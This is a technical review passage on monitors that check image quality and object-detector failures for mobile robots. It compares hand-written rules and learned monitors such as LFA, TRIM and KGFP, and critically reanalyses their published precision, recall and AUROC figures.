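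### What accepting every image would score

The team's first test used a single threshold per rule and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Good images were the positive class, so a random ordering would score about the share of good images in the set. With the two lowest grades counted as bad, that share was 0.857 for sharpness and 0.837 for usability. The high-frequency rule ranked the images well, scoring 0.988 for sharpness and 0.983 for usability. The optical-flow rule scored only 0.561 at telling moving pictures from still ones, below the 0.788 expected from a random ordering.

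The second test added the warning class and the soft boundaries, and reported each rule at the thresholds with the highest F1. The results for usability were:

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest bin | 0.9828 | 1.0000 | 0.9913 |
| Largest dark patch | 0.9052 | 0.9891 | 0.9453 |
| Filled bins | 0.8374 | 1.0000 | 0.9115 |
| Bin distribution | 0.8374 | 1.0000 | 0.9115 |
| High-frequency energy | 0.8374 | 1.0000 | 0.9115 |
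| Largest bright patch | 0.8370 | 0.9971 | 0.9101 |
| *Accepting every image* | *0.8374* | *1.0000* | *0.9115* |

The last row shows the result of accepting every image without applying a rule. Of the 406 images, 340 (0.8374) had a usability grade of 3 or higher. Three of the six rules match this figure to the fourth decimal, and the bright-patch rule falls slightly below it. A monitor can therefore reach an F1 of 0.91 without ever raising an alarm, while passing all 66 bad images. If bad images are the positive class, as a safety engineer would count them, the recall of such a monitor is zero.

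The high-frequency rule for sharpness also scored the same as accepting everything, with a precision of 0.8571 (348 of 406) and a recall of 1. It had ranked the images best in the first test, so a sensible threshold should have beaten that baseline easily. Ingibergsson and colleagues noticed the weak result and suspected the filter or the labels.

The direction of the comparisons could also explain the results of both tests. A high value is a good sign for the filled-bins and high-frequency rules but a bad sign for the largest-bin and patch rules. If high values were counted as good for every rule in the first test and as bad in the second, each test would favour the rules that did well in it. On sharpness, the largest-bin rule scored 0.738 in the first test, well below random order, and had the best F1 in the second. Anyone who reuses these thresholds should first check the direction of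 each comparison.

The top F1 score, 0.9913 for the largest-bin rule on sharpness, does not show how many blurred images the rule would stop. The rule had a precision of 0.9901 and a recall of 0.9925. With 406 images, only one set of counts produces these figures: 399 true positives, 4 false positives, 3 false negatives and no true negatives. But 58 of the images had one of the two lowest sharpness grades, so the evaluation must have counted most of them as true positives. Either soft boundaries allowed the rule to accept these images without an error being counted, or correct rejections were also counted as true positives.

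All five rules scored a perfect 1.0 for under-exposure. Exposure has only three grades, one for each class, so every grade lies next to a border. A rule that returned "warning" for every image would also score 1.0, because it would never be more than one step off and the soft boundaries allow errors of that size. Ingibergsson and colleagues identified this flaw, set the exposure results aside and recommended at least four grades per scale.

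They then tested whether the thresholds carry over to new images by choosing them on a random half of the images and applying them to the other half, in 200 runs. The mean F1 for usability fell only from 0.912 to 0.907 for the high-frequency rule and from 0.947 to 0.940 for the dark-patch rule, which they took as a sign that the thresholds did not overfit. This is weak evidence for the high-frequency rule, because a threshold that accepts nearly every image has little room to overfit. Its mean precision on the second halves was 0.836, almost exactly the share of usable images. The dark-patch rule kept its F1 lead of about three points. The largest-bin rule, which had the best scores, was not part of this test. The images also came from a stereo camera, so a random split can put the left image of a pair in one half and the nearly identical right image in the other.

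Ingibergsson and colleagues call the image set too small for definite conclusions and present the rules as a first look at possible safety functions. Their most useful result is probably from the simple ranking test, in which one readable formula separated sharp from blurred images well. The number of stops this formula would cause on a working machine depends on a threshold that the study did not establish.

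In *Image quality safety model for the safety of the intended functionality* (2024), Lee, Schätzle and colleagues report a validation accuracy of about 90% for their newer monitor for farm machines. Accuracy combines missed alarms and false alarms in one figure, and it also depends on the mix of images. A monitor that accepted every image in the older set of 406 would be 84% accurate.

### Languages for writing rules

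The main argument for hand-written rules is certification, which requires a certifier to read the code. A one-line rule can become pages of C++ once the code to fetch images, convert them and send commands is added. Ingibergsson and colleagues therefore developed the Vision Safety Language (ViSaL), a small programming language for such rules. The developer writes the histogram test and its thresholds, and a generator turns them into code that uses only a restricted part of a general-purpose language. At runtime, each rule returns "ok", "warn" or "bad".

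Ingibergsson, Suvei and colleagues (2016), in *Towards a DSL for Perception-Based Safety Systems*, sketched what a full rule set for an orchard robot could look like:

- If the pedestrian detector reports a person within 5 metres, ask the person to move away. Within 3 metres, also limit the speed, and within 1 metre, stop.
- If fewer than 30% of the histogram bins contain pixels, limit the speed. Below 10%, stop.
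- If fewer than 32 of the lidar's beams work, limit the speed. Below 26, stop.

The team built these functions on a small robot in 8,454 lines of C++ and Python, and estimated that the proposed language would need 14 lines. A reviewer would save less work than the difference in length, because the 14 lines work only if the pedestrian detector, the lidar driver and the code generator behind them are correct, and someone has to examine those as well. However, a safety engineer can compare the distances and limits with the hazard analysis without reading the rest, and the generator needs only one review for many robots.

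Ingibergsson, Hanenberg and colleagues (2018) set out to test whether people do read such rules more easily, using a robot safety language. Their paper, *Experience report*, covers the pitfalls of preparing a randomised trial against a general-purpose language and how to avoid them. Better evidence comes from a different field. In a controlled experiment by Klanten, Hanenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Readability of Domain-Specific Languages*, students had to work out the type of an expression in a programming language from either formal inference rules or equivalent Java code. They took almost twice as long with Java and made more mistakes. However, the task did not involve robots, and finding one answer is different from looking for a missing case, as a certifier would.

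*Towards Rule-Based Dynamic Safety Monitoring for Mobile Robots*, by Adam, Larsen and colleagues, presents an older language that covers the whole robot. It was written for ROS, the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework in which separate programs exchange messages over named channels. The rules read these messages, so the robot's own programs can stay as they are. Under one rule, a motor counts as "erratic" if, for 0.4 seconds, the software commands a speed above 0.02 metres per second in either direction while the wheel sensor reports no movement. If the motor stays erratic for one more second, the robot stops. A compiler translates the rules into Python, and the resulting monitor evaluates them ten times a second.

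Adam and colleagues caused each fault ten times, on a small real robot or in a simulator, and the robot stopped in every run, though often late.

| Fault | Shortest delay under the rule | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right wheel sensor disconnected | 1.4 s | 2.07 s | 2.66 s |
| Left motor at full speed | 0.5 s | 1.71 s | 2.13 s |
| Robot spinning too fast (simulated) | 0.7 s | 8.15 s | 10.32 s |
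| The same, with the waiting time cut to 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.17 s | 0.21 s |

The waiting time caused most of this. The condition has to hold without interruption, so a single reading that doesn't meet it restarts the wait. The disconnected sensor produced electrical noise that looked like movement. In the spinning test, the robot's controller kept correcting the speed and briefly brought it below the limit. Cutting the wait solved the problem in the simulator, but on a real machine it could produce more false alarms.

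A camera rule can stop the robot after an unbroken run of bad frames, or after a set number of bad frames within a sliding window. Suppose a rule requires half a second of consecutive bad frames, which is five frames at ten frames per second, and low sun dazzles the camera on four frames out of every five. The fifth frame always resets the count, so the robot keeps driving with only one usable frame in five. A sliding-window rule that requires four bad frames out of the last five would stop it.

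Huang, Erdogan and colleagues (2014) also generate monitors for ROS, but from formal specifications, and they tried them on a commercial robot. The monitors intercept messages between the robot's programs. A safety monitor that can hold back a command in this way does not depend on the faulty program to obey a stop signal.

### Rules for the detector's boxes

Rules can also test the detector's output boxes. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) calls such tests model assertions and groups them into classes. One class requires consistency between sources such as two models, two sensors or two views of the same scene. Another uses knowledge of the physical domain.

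The simplest consistency rule detects flicker. If a person has a box in the first and third of three consecutive frames, there should be one in the second. This works well on a recording, where an engineer can use the alarms to pick frames for labelling and retraining. On a moving robot, the rule can detect a miss only after the box has returned, when the danger from that miss is over. To help in time, it has to raise an alarm as soon as a box disappears, but then it also raises one whenever someone walks behind a tree or out of view.

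Temporal logic makes it possible to state such conditions exactly. It extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always" and "within the next k frames". An engineer could write

always ( person(x) and not near_edge(x) → person(x) within the next 3 frames )

where x is one tracked object. The edge condition excuses people who leave the picture, and the three frames excuse short gaps. The tolerance costs distance: a robot at 1.5 metres per second covers 45 centimetres in three frames at ten frames per second. *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* presents this kind of logic mainly as a tool for development. Its developers want to search recordings for particular driving scenes without labelling them by hand, and to give car makers and their suppliers a common language for requirements.

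Other rules describe what a plausible scene looks like. In *Plants Don't Walk on the Street*, Adilova, Schulz and colleagues wrote rules for traffic scenes, one of which states that an object on the pavement and close to a traffic light is probably a pedestrian. Because this is usually but not always true, they used probabilistic soft logic, which gives every statement a truth value between 0 and 1. To combine a rule's conditions, it adds their values and subtracts one less than the number of conditions, with a minimum of zero. If an object is on the pavement to degree 0.9 and close to a second object to degree 0.8, and the second object is a traffic light to degree 0.9, the conditions hold to degree 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 − 2 = 0.6. If the system then rates the first object as a pedestrian only to degree 0.2, it violates the rule by 0.4. The penalty is the square of this amount, 0.4² = 0.16, multiplied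 by the rule's weight. The software looks for the truth values with the lowest total penalty.

People wrote these rules, and their weights were learned from training data, which also revealed bad guesses. For example, a rule that an object near a traffic sign is more likely to be a pedestrian received a weight of around 0.00001, which effectively removed it.

Adilova and colleagues tested the rules together with a small network that assigns a class to every pixel of a road image. They added artificial fog, frost, snow and excess brightness at five levels of severity. The network's scores for pedestrians, signs and traffic lights fell sharply, while the rules' scores hardly changed. However, the rules used object outlines taken from the correct labels, which the artificial weather did not affect. The test therefore shows that context can help to classify an object that has already been located.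 A robot would have no outline for a person its detector missed. Adilova and colleagues propose, as future work, a rule that a pedestrian should not vanish between two frames.

### Arms and legs without a person

A check on body parts can reveal a person who never had a box. Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, added a second detector for eight parts, including heads, torsos, hands and feet. A simple rule compares its boxes with those of the person detector. It raises an alarm if at least one body part belongs to nobody, which means that for every person box

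area(part ∩ person) < α × area(part)

where α is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the person detector returns an empty list, any visible hand is enough for an alarm. The comparison is a hand-written rule, although the part detector is a neural network with errors of its own.

The team used 11,691 everyday photographs of people from the COCO dataset. For comparison, they replaced the part detector with a second person detector. In a third version, a single network detected both people and parts. The table shows the results with the FCOS detector design; its last two rows follow from the published counts.

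| | Second person detector | Separate part detector | One network for people and parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a missed person | 3,885 | 3,885 | 3,834 |
| True alarms | 373 | 1,698 | 1,982 |
| False alarms | 55 | 495 | 355 |
| Recall | 10% | 44% | 52% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.7% | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| Trusted images with a missed person | 31.2% | 23.0% | 19.8% |

The second person detector probably added so little because it had learned the same task from the same images as the first, and so missed many of the same people. Detecting body parts is a different task, and a hand can be clearly visible when a crate hides most of the person. With two other detector designs, the separate part detector caught 40% and 42% of the images with a missed person, so the benefit does not depend on one network.

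Without a monitor, 33.2% of the images contained a missed person. Among the images that the best version of the monitor accepted, the figure was about 20%, still far too high for a robot working among people. The detectors were weak because they were trained on only 13,483 images. A better detector would miss fewer people, but the remaining misses might be harder to catch because the body parts would also be difficult to find. Some of the failures were badly placed boxes rather than missing ones, and the rule may pass these because the arms and legs still lie inside the box.

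The reverse check, which looks for a reported person without any body parts, did worse. It flagged 21% of the images that contained a false person with FCOS and a separate part detector, and 17% and 9% with the other two designs. Reporting a person who is not there is the less serious error for a robot, because it causes a needless stop.

### A clear image and an empty list

The six image rules do not depend on the detector's output, so they all pass a sharp, well-exposed frame even when the detector misses a worker in it. Ingibergsson and colleagues later put a decision tree of image rules around the detector YOLO, but combining the rules does not let them catch such a miss.

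Most rules about boxes cannot catch a missed worker when the detector reports no people in the frame. "Every person in this frame must also appear in the next" is automatically true when the list of people is empty, and "stop if a detected person is within 1 metre" never applies. A flicker or temporal rule needs an earlier detection, and a scene rule needs an outline. To catch the miss, a rule needs a source that still responds to the worker, such as a part detector that finds a boot, or a lidar whose returns from an unexplained obstacle can stop the vehicle. In the body-part test with FCOS and a separate part detector, there was no alarm for 56% of the images with a missed person.

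## Tests of learned monitors on recorded data

Even when the detector returns an empty list, some of its activations may respond to the person it missed. Nobody can say in advance which of the several thousand activations to check, but a monitor can learn this from examples.

### The training recipe

Nearly all the studies build their monitors in the same way:

1. They freeze the detector, so that its errors stay the same while the monitor learns to predict them.
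2. They run it on labelled recordings and mark every frame, or every box, as a success or a failure.
3. They train a second model, usually a much smaller one, to predict these marks from a signal that will also be available on the robot, such as the boxes' scores or the activations.
4. They choose an alarm threshold and test the monitor on data that neither model has used before.

The recordings in step 2 should be new to the detector, because a detector usually makes fewer mistakes on images it has trained on. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, trained the detector on one set of driving data and the monitor on a second, then tested them on a third. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, set aside part of the same data for their monitor. Zimmermann and colleagues trained their monitor on photographs from YOLOv8's training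 data, and also chose their threshold on such photographs. Their monitor therefore probably had fewer failures to learn from, and its 5% false-alarm rate may not hold on new photographs.

Failures are usually rarer than successes. In the training data of *TRIM*, 13.5% of the lidar frames contain a miss, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on the other 86.5%. To discourage this, *TRIM* trains its monitor on a balanced sample of failed and good frames. Keser and Knoll instead give each failed frame a larger weight.

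### How an average can hide a missed person

Early monitors learned to predict average precision, the usual measure of a detector's quality. For one class of object, this is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold varies, and researchers then take the mean over all classes. Rahman and colleagues averaged it over two classes, vehicles and pedestrians, in windows of ten frames, and treated a window as critical if the mean fell below 0.4.

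Suppose all ten frames show several cars and the same pedestrian, and the detector finds every car but never the pedestrian. Average precision is then 1 for vehicles and 0 for pedestrians. The mean is 0.5, and the monitor learns to accept this window. In a crowd, a detector that finds nine out of ten people with no false boxes still scores about 0.9 for pedestrians.

Rahman and colleagues used averaging because a detector's score can jump between two nearly identical frames, and a monitor that followed each jump would raise needless alarms. But a safety layer has to notice even a single pedestrian, so Keser and Knoll mark a frame as failed if any labelled object lacks a box of the right class with an overlap of at least 0.5. This label has a weakness, because a distant parked car counts as much as a person in front of the bumper, so *TRIM* counts only objects in a corridor 50 metres long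 and 11 metres wide ahead of the car.

### Scores and boxes

The detector's own output is the easiest signal to obtain. *MetaDetect* (Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann, 2020) uses a second model to assess each reported box, a task called meta-classification. The model takes 46 numbers plus one per class, including the box's score, size and shape, how many overlapping candidates it displaced during non-maximum suppression, and how much those candidates differed from one another. Detectors tend to produce many candidates around a real object, so the number of candidates alone had a correlation of 0.71 with how well the box fitted an object, compared with 0.82 for the score.

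In meta-classification, a simple model such as gradient boosting (a sum of many small decision trees) uses these numbers to predict whether the box overlaps a real object by at least half. Meta-regression predicts the amount of overlap. Schubert and colleagues report an AUROC of up to 0.9993 for meta-classification. This is far better than most figures for predicting misses, but the task is easier because the monitor scores only boxes the detector has produced, and a missed person has no box. On a robot, the monitor would mainly prevent stops for objects that are not there.

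A detector's confidence scores can mislead a monitor that looks for missed objects. *TRIM* tests a monitor that raises an alarm when the highest score in a frame is low. The monitor's AUROC was 0.436, worse than chance, probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects and so have a higher highest score. A monitor that learned from the detector's confidence scores did better in tests by Keser and Knoll, reaching an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85. Uncertainty estimates also correlate only imperfectly with detection errors, according to earlier findings cited by Kassem-Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024) in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*.

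Meta-classification helps with missed objects when it also judges the candidates that the detector discarded. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) proposes filtering candidates by the meta-classifier's probability, so that a box with a low detector score can be kept if its other features suggest a correct detection. In *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, Zhou and Jia (2026) tested this idea on 319 photographs of crowds with 7,246 labelled people. They kept every candidate with a score of at least 0.005, up to 1,000 per image, and trained a gradient boosting model to recognise those that matched a person.

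| Method | People found | Boxes that match nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's normal output | 5,684 | 1,342 |
| Best untrained way of merging candidates | 5,848 | 1,387 |
| Trained on 138 features in the style of *MetaDetect* | 6,002 | 1,392 |
| Trained on 100 features, including overlap with the normal output | 6,004 | 1,366 |

The version with 100 features reduced the share of missed people from 21.6% to 17.1% with almost no additional false boxes. It found 430 people the detector had missed but lost 110 the detector had found, a net gain of 320. A safety layer can avoid those losses by keeping the detector's normal boxes and treating the new method's additional boxes as grounds for an alarm. This combination covers 6,114 people but produces more false boxes. For the remaining 15.6% of people, neither method accepted any candidate.

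The benefit also shrank on other data. On street videos, the same trained model found 3,030 of 4,491 people, compared with 2,981 for the normal output. On a third set of images, Zhou and Jia found no improvement.

### Activations

In *Did You Miss the Sign?*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) searched a detector's activations for traffic signs it had missed. The detector missed 25% of the signs on Belgian roads in normal weather, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. Lowering its score threshold did not solve the problem, because bringing the miss rate in rain or fog back to 25% meant accepting every candidate the detector produced.

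Their monitor searches for patches of strong activation where the detector reported no sign. For each patch, it records the highest value in each of 4,640 channels (the separate grids of numbers that make up a network's activations), and a small network predicts from these values whether the detector missed a sign there. At a threshold that caught 80% of the misses, 90% of the alarms on the Belgian images were correct. In fog, the figure fell to 76.5%. A comparison network given the rejected image regions instead of the activations achieved only 49% in normal weather. However, the 80% excludes missed signs that left no strong patch of activation, since these never reached the monitor.

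The later monitor by Rahman and colleagues, which predicts average precision over ten frames, uses activations from all the layers of the detector's backbone, the part that turns the image into features. Across two detectors and four combinations of driving data, its AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.93. A monitor that used only the last layer scored 0.56 to 0.75, and one that used hand-picked statistics of the boxes scored 0.53 to 0.65. In five of the eight cases, the reported AUROC is lower than is possible given the study's other figures for the same test, so the exact values should be treated with some caution. Average precision is also easier to predict than a single missed object, because it falls when a whole scene is difficult, for instance at night.

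### LFA

Keser and Knoll built LFA, a monitor that learns which layers matter. It averages each channel over the whole image, giving one list of numbers for each of the backbone's four stages. A small attention network (a model that learns how much weight to give each of its inputs) combines the four lists and predicts whether the frame contains a miss. They tested LFA on two driving datasets, KITTI (7,481 images, a fifth of them for testing) and the larger, more varied BDD100K. The table compares LFA with an older monitor that uses only the last stage.

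| Data and detector | AUROC, last stage | AUROC, LFA | Missed alarms, last stage | Missed alarms, LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.8908 | 0.9118 | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.7932 | 0.8422 | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.7744 | 0.8045 | 33.3% | 13.2% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.6973 | 0.7161 | 4.2% | 3.1% |

LFA has the higher AUROC in every row. However, AUROC averages over all thresholds and a robot uses only one, so a monitor with a higher AUROC can still miss more failures. In the first row, where LFA's AUROC is the highest in the table, it misses 21% of the failed frames, compared with 6% for the older monitor.

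If the published F1 scores were calculated with failed frames as the positive class, they imply that for every 1,000 frames with a miss, LFA caught 790 and raised 13 false alarms, while the older monitor caught 940 and raised 36. Few safety engineers would give up 150 caught failures to avoid 23 false alarms. The ranking might differ at another threshold, but Keser and Knoll give results for only one.

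The paper explains the result in the first row by saying that DETR makes few errors on KITTI, so failed frames are rare. But its own figures suggest that they were common in the test set. On the same reading of F1, 96% of the older monitor's alarms were correct. With an AUROC of 0.89, this is possible only if about 60% or more of the test frames contained a miss.

In the last row, LFA missed only 3.1% of the failed frames, but nearly one in three of its alarms was false. With an AUROC of 0.7161, this means that LFA raised false alarms on at least 26% of the good frames, and on more than half of them if its curve of recall against false alarms has the usual bowed shape.

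When Keser and Knoll replaced the attention network with a plain average of the four stages, missed alarms on KITTI with Faster R-CNN rose from 19.9% to 27.8%. The network learned to give half of the weight to the second stage on KITTI and two-thirds to the third stage on BDD100K. Keser and Knoll suspect that the deeper stages cope better with BDD100K's changes of weather and light. A team that moves a robot from a warehouse to a farmyard should therefore expect to retrain the monitor, even if the detector stays the same.

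Some of LFA's false alarms occurred on images with incomplete labels, which Keser and Knoll see as a sign that the monitor can reveal gaps in the data. In the examples they show, however, the detector had found the unlabelled vehicles and bicycle, so the alarms would still be false if the labels were complete.

### TRIM and sequences of lidar scans

A parked van may gradually hide a pedestrian over several frames, and a monitor that processes one frame at a time cannot use that change. *TRIM* uses four frames, which span 1.5 seconds in its data. It reads the activations of CenterPoint, a lidar detector, on NuScenes, a collection of 20-second car drives. For every channel at three points in the detector, it calculates the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles, which makes 3,200 numbers in all. A small network then processes the sequence using only current and earlier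 frames, so it can run live.

The best version leaves out the last of the three points and keeps 1,920 numbers. Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same monitor with a single frame. At a threshold that catches 95% of the failures, using the sequence instead of a single frame reduced false alarms from 82% of good frames to 76%. With all three points, four frames gave about the same false alarm rate as one (82.7% and 82.6%), but eight frames reduced it to 77%. Earlier activations were more informative than later ones, whereas LFA gave the first stage of a camera detector almost no weight.

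The monitor can also predict a miss in advance. The three-point version had an AUROC of 0.692 for misses in the present frame, 0.697 for those half a second ahead and 0.687 for those 1.5 seconds ahead. Part of this advance prediction may come from recognizing current misses that persist, because an object that the detector misses now is often still missed a second later.

The test set has 6,019 frames, and the detector missed at least one object in 918 of them. One can calculate the best version's coverage at different levels of risk from the published false-alarm rates. Each row is a point on the resulting risk-coverage curve.

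| Failures caught | Failures let through | Good frames stopped | Frames trusted | Failure rate among trusted frames | Extra false alarms per extra failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no monitor) | 918 | 0% | 100% | 15.3% | – |
| 50% | 459 | 24% | 72% | 10.6% | 2.7 |
| 80% | 184 | 50% | 45% | 6.7% | 4.9 |
| 90% | 92 | 64% | 32% | 4.8% | 7.8 |
| 95% | 46 | 76% | 21% | 3.6% | 13 |

A vehicle that stops on four frames out of five would still miss something in one out of every 28 frames that the monitor trusts. According to the last column, raising the share of failures caught from 90% to 95% makes sense only for an operator who considers a miss at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm. But an operator who considers a miss as bad as 200 stops, as in the earlier example, would accept a risk of at most 0.5% per frame, and even the strictest setting in the table has seven times that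 risk. To catch 99% of the failures, every version of the monitor had to stop the vehicle on at least 92% of the good frames.

These rates overstate the danger in one respect, because many of the 918 failures would not have changed what the car did. The failures include missed trucks and trailers as well as people, and boxes that were more than three metres off.

The table is too favourable because its thresholds hit each target exactly on the test frames, whereas a team has to choose its threshold on other data. Three training runs that differed only in their random starting values show how far the result can drift. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the resulting monitors caught 66% of the failures on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. *TRIM* recommends the monitor as an additional signal for a larger safety system and advises against using it as the only alarm.

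### Comparing the detector with a second vision model

A general-purpose vision model is trained on far more varied images than most detectors are, so its description of a scene may contain information the detector lacks. In *DECIDER*, Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues applied this idea to image classification. They used a vision-language model to build a second version of the classifier that relies on task-relevant features, and treated disagreement between the two as a warning.

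KGFP, a monitor by Zimmermann and colleagues, compares the activations of the detector YOLOv8 with the vision model DINO's description of the same image. A network merges YOLOv8's activations at three scales, for small, medium and large objects, and can also use DINO's description. KGFP then converts the merged activations and DINO's description into vectors of 64 numbers each. Training reduces the angle between the two vectors for images in which the detector found everybody and increases it for the rest. KGFP raises an alarm when the angle exceeds about 33 degrees.

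Zimmermann and colleagues chose the angle between the two lists because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. If a strange image turned both lists into noise, they would almost always be nearly perpendicular, and the monitor would raise an alarm by default.

The tests of KGFP used 2,693 photographs with 10,777 labelled people, and six collections of images in other visual styles. The table gives the share of people that the detector found. The last column gives the results for the best of three monitors that raise an alarm when YOLOv8's activations look unfamiliar.

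| Images | All images | Accepted by KGFP | Accepted by the best unfamiliarity monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Crafts and toys | 31.5% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% | 32.8% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| *Average of the six styles* | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

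On ordinary photographs, the share of people missed in accepted images fell from 35.7% to 15.5%. Most of this gain came from combining the two networks. A monitor trained on the same labels but using only DINO's description reached 69.1%. One that used both networks, with an ordinary classifier in place of the angle, reached 83.7%, so the angle itself added less than one percentage point.

The benefit also depends on what share of images KGFP rejects, which Zimmermann and colleagues do not publish. Their recall figures do give a minimum for the share of people in rejected images. If the detector found 64.3% of all people and 84.5% of those in accepted images, then at most 64.3 / 84.5, or 76%, of the people were in accepted images, and at least 24% were in rejected ones. The 24% figure assumes that the detector found nobody in the rejected images. If it found 40% of the people there, which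 is more plausible, 45% of all people were in rejected images.

The share of images is probably smaller, because crowded photographs contain more people and are more likely to include a miss. KGFP's AUROC on these photographs was 0.929. If the scores of safe and unsafe images both follow bell curves of equal width, KGFP would catch about two-thirds of the unsafe images at a 5% false-alarm rate. It would then reject about 26% of all images if a third are unsafe, and 36% if half are. A robot that discards at least a quarter of its frames and still misses 15.5% of the people in the rest is far from safe.

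The results for other styles are much weaker. In the cartoons that KGFP accepted, the detector had missed four people out of five, so a good monitor would have rejected nearly all of these images. KGFP did not raise the hoped-for default alarm often enough. It still ranked the images in the six styles fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.803, which suggests that the threshold from ordinary photographs was part of the problem. Recall in the new styles was 34.2% according to the study's results, although its conclusion gives 85% for these styles as well. For a mobile robot, the results for rain, snow and fog matter more than those for tattoos, and there KGFP reduced the share of missed people only from 33.9% to 28.6%.

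### Unfamiliar images and failed detections

The monitors in the last column of the table are among many that look for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the detector's training data. Such monitors are practical because they need only examples of normal operation, not labelled failures. Dario and colleagues report that safety authorities such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency stress the need for these checks, but that researchers have designed most of them for image classifiers and very few for object detectors.

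A detector can work well on unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones. For example, it may find every worker at a building site it has never seen, but miss one in the yard where its training images were taken. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that the line between familiar and unfamiliar images is also unclear. As they brightened test photographs in steps, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. No step clearly marks where the photographs become unfamiliar, and after the first step the classifier still got most of them right.

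They then tested how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would help. Since they knew which test images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a monitor that rejected all of those and accepted the rest. They did this for two classifiers and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, which contained new kinds of object, blurred, pixelated or brightened pictures, or deliberately manipulated pictures. Even with new kinds of object, where the classifier is always wrong, this monitor missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. With altered pictures, it missed more errors and also rejected many of the classifier's correct answers.

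The ranking of real monitors also depended on what the test measured. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, and the one that caught the most errors did not stand out in the test for unfamiliar images. A team that selects a monitor by its ability to recognise unfamiliar images may therefore pick the wrong one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) follows the advice of Guérin and colleagues and defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the image comes from.

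These experiments used small images with one object each. Zimmermann and colleagues extended the finding to a person detector. On ordinary photographs, the three unfamiliarity monitors had an AUROC of 0.525 to 0.543 for predicting missed people, hardly better than chance. KGFP had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from labelled failures, while the other three received only safe images. But the test was meant to find out whether unfamiliarity can replace such labels, and on these photographs it could not. On sketches and handmade figures, where the change of style caused most of the failures, one unfamiliarity monitor did better than KGFP.

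Leaving out images that the network misclassifies can improve a monitor trained without failure labels. Such a monitor learns the range of normal activations from the network's training images. In the study by Guérin and colleagues, one classifier got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, and many of these were outliers that widened the normal range. Leaving out such images raised the share of errors that a simple monitor caught from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no loss of precision.

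### Running time

The studies measured running time on different computers, and some of them left out part of the work.

| Monitor | Additional model | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Rescoring of candidates, Zhou and Jia | Gradient-boosted decision trees | About 95 ms per image, including the detector |
| Average precision over ten frames, Rahman and colleagues | Small network, 243 MB of graphics memory | 3.34 ms, compared with 28.11 ms for the detector |
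| LFA | Attention network with 1.8 million parameters | Less than 1 ms |
| *TRIM* | Network with about 419,000 parameters | 0.159 ms on a processor, plus less than 1 ms on a graphics card for the statistics |
| KGFP | DINO (86 million parameters) and a network with 2.6 million | Not measured |

Monitors that reuse the detector's activations add little computation because the detector has already computed most of what they need. The monitor by Rahman and colleagues adds 12% to the detector's running time. The timing figure for TRIM leaves out the time to copy activations out of the detector, and its statistics ran on an RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card that is faster and draws more power than the computers on most mobile robots.

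KGFP is the exception, because DINO has to process every image from the start. A bigger vision model would require more computation without helping. KGFP did slightly worse on ordinary photographs with CLIP, which has 427 million parameters, than with DINO.

The number of features predicts running time poorly. The two rescoring methods of Zhou and Jia use 100 and 138 features, yet both took about 95 milliseconds after optimisation. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 14 centimetres in that time.

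All the monitors that read activations also need access to the detector's internals, which a supplier that delivers only the final bounding boxes may not provide. Each monitor learns the errors of one particular network, so, as Guérin and colleagues point out, a different network will probably need a different monitor. A team that updates its detector has to run it on the labelled recordings again, mark the new failures, retrain the monitor and choose the threshold again.

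## Direct comparisons of hand-written and learned layers

The published scores of image rules and learned monitors come from different images, detectors and definitions of failure, so they cannot show which kind of layer works better. That would require testing both on the same data. For mobile robots, the closest study to such a test is *Increasing Safety by Combining Multiple Declarative Rules in Robotic Perception Systems*, a 2017 workshop paper on field robots. The team combined the image rules that Ingibergsson and colleagues had tested one at a time, then placed the best combination in front of a neural detector.

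### Merging rules by hand

The rules grade each picture as good, warning or bad, and their grades can conflict, for instance when a well-exposed picture is blurred. The simplest way to merge them is to take the worst grade. The team made this the default and wrote exceptions, which the software checks in a fixed order. The first exception that applies decides the verdict.

In the top-down method, a developer writes the exceptions from experience. The published example has four:

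1. If four different rules give a warning, the image is bad.
2. If the high-frequency rule gives a warning and at least one of the two patch rules does too, the image is bad.
3. If both patch rules give a warning, the image is bad.
4. If both patch rules, the largest-bin rule and any one other rule give "good", the image is good.

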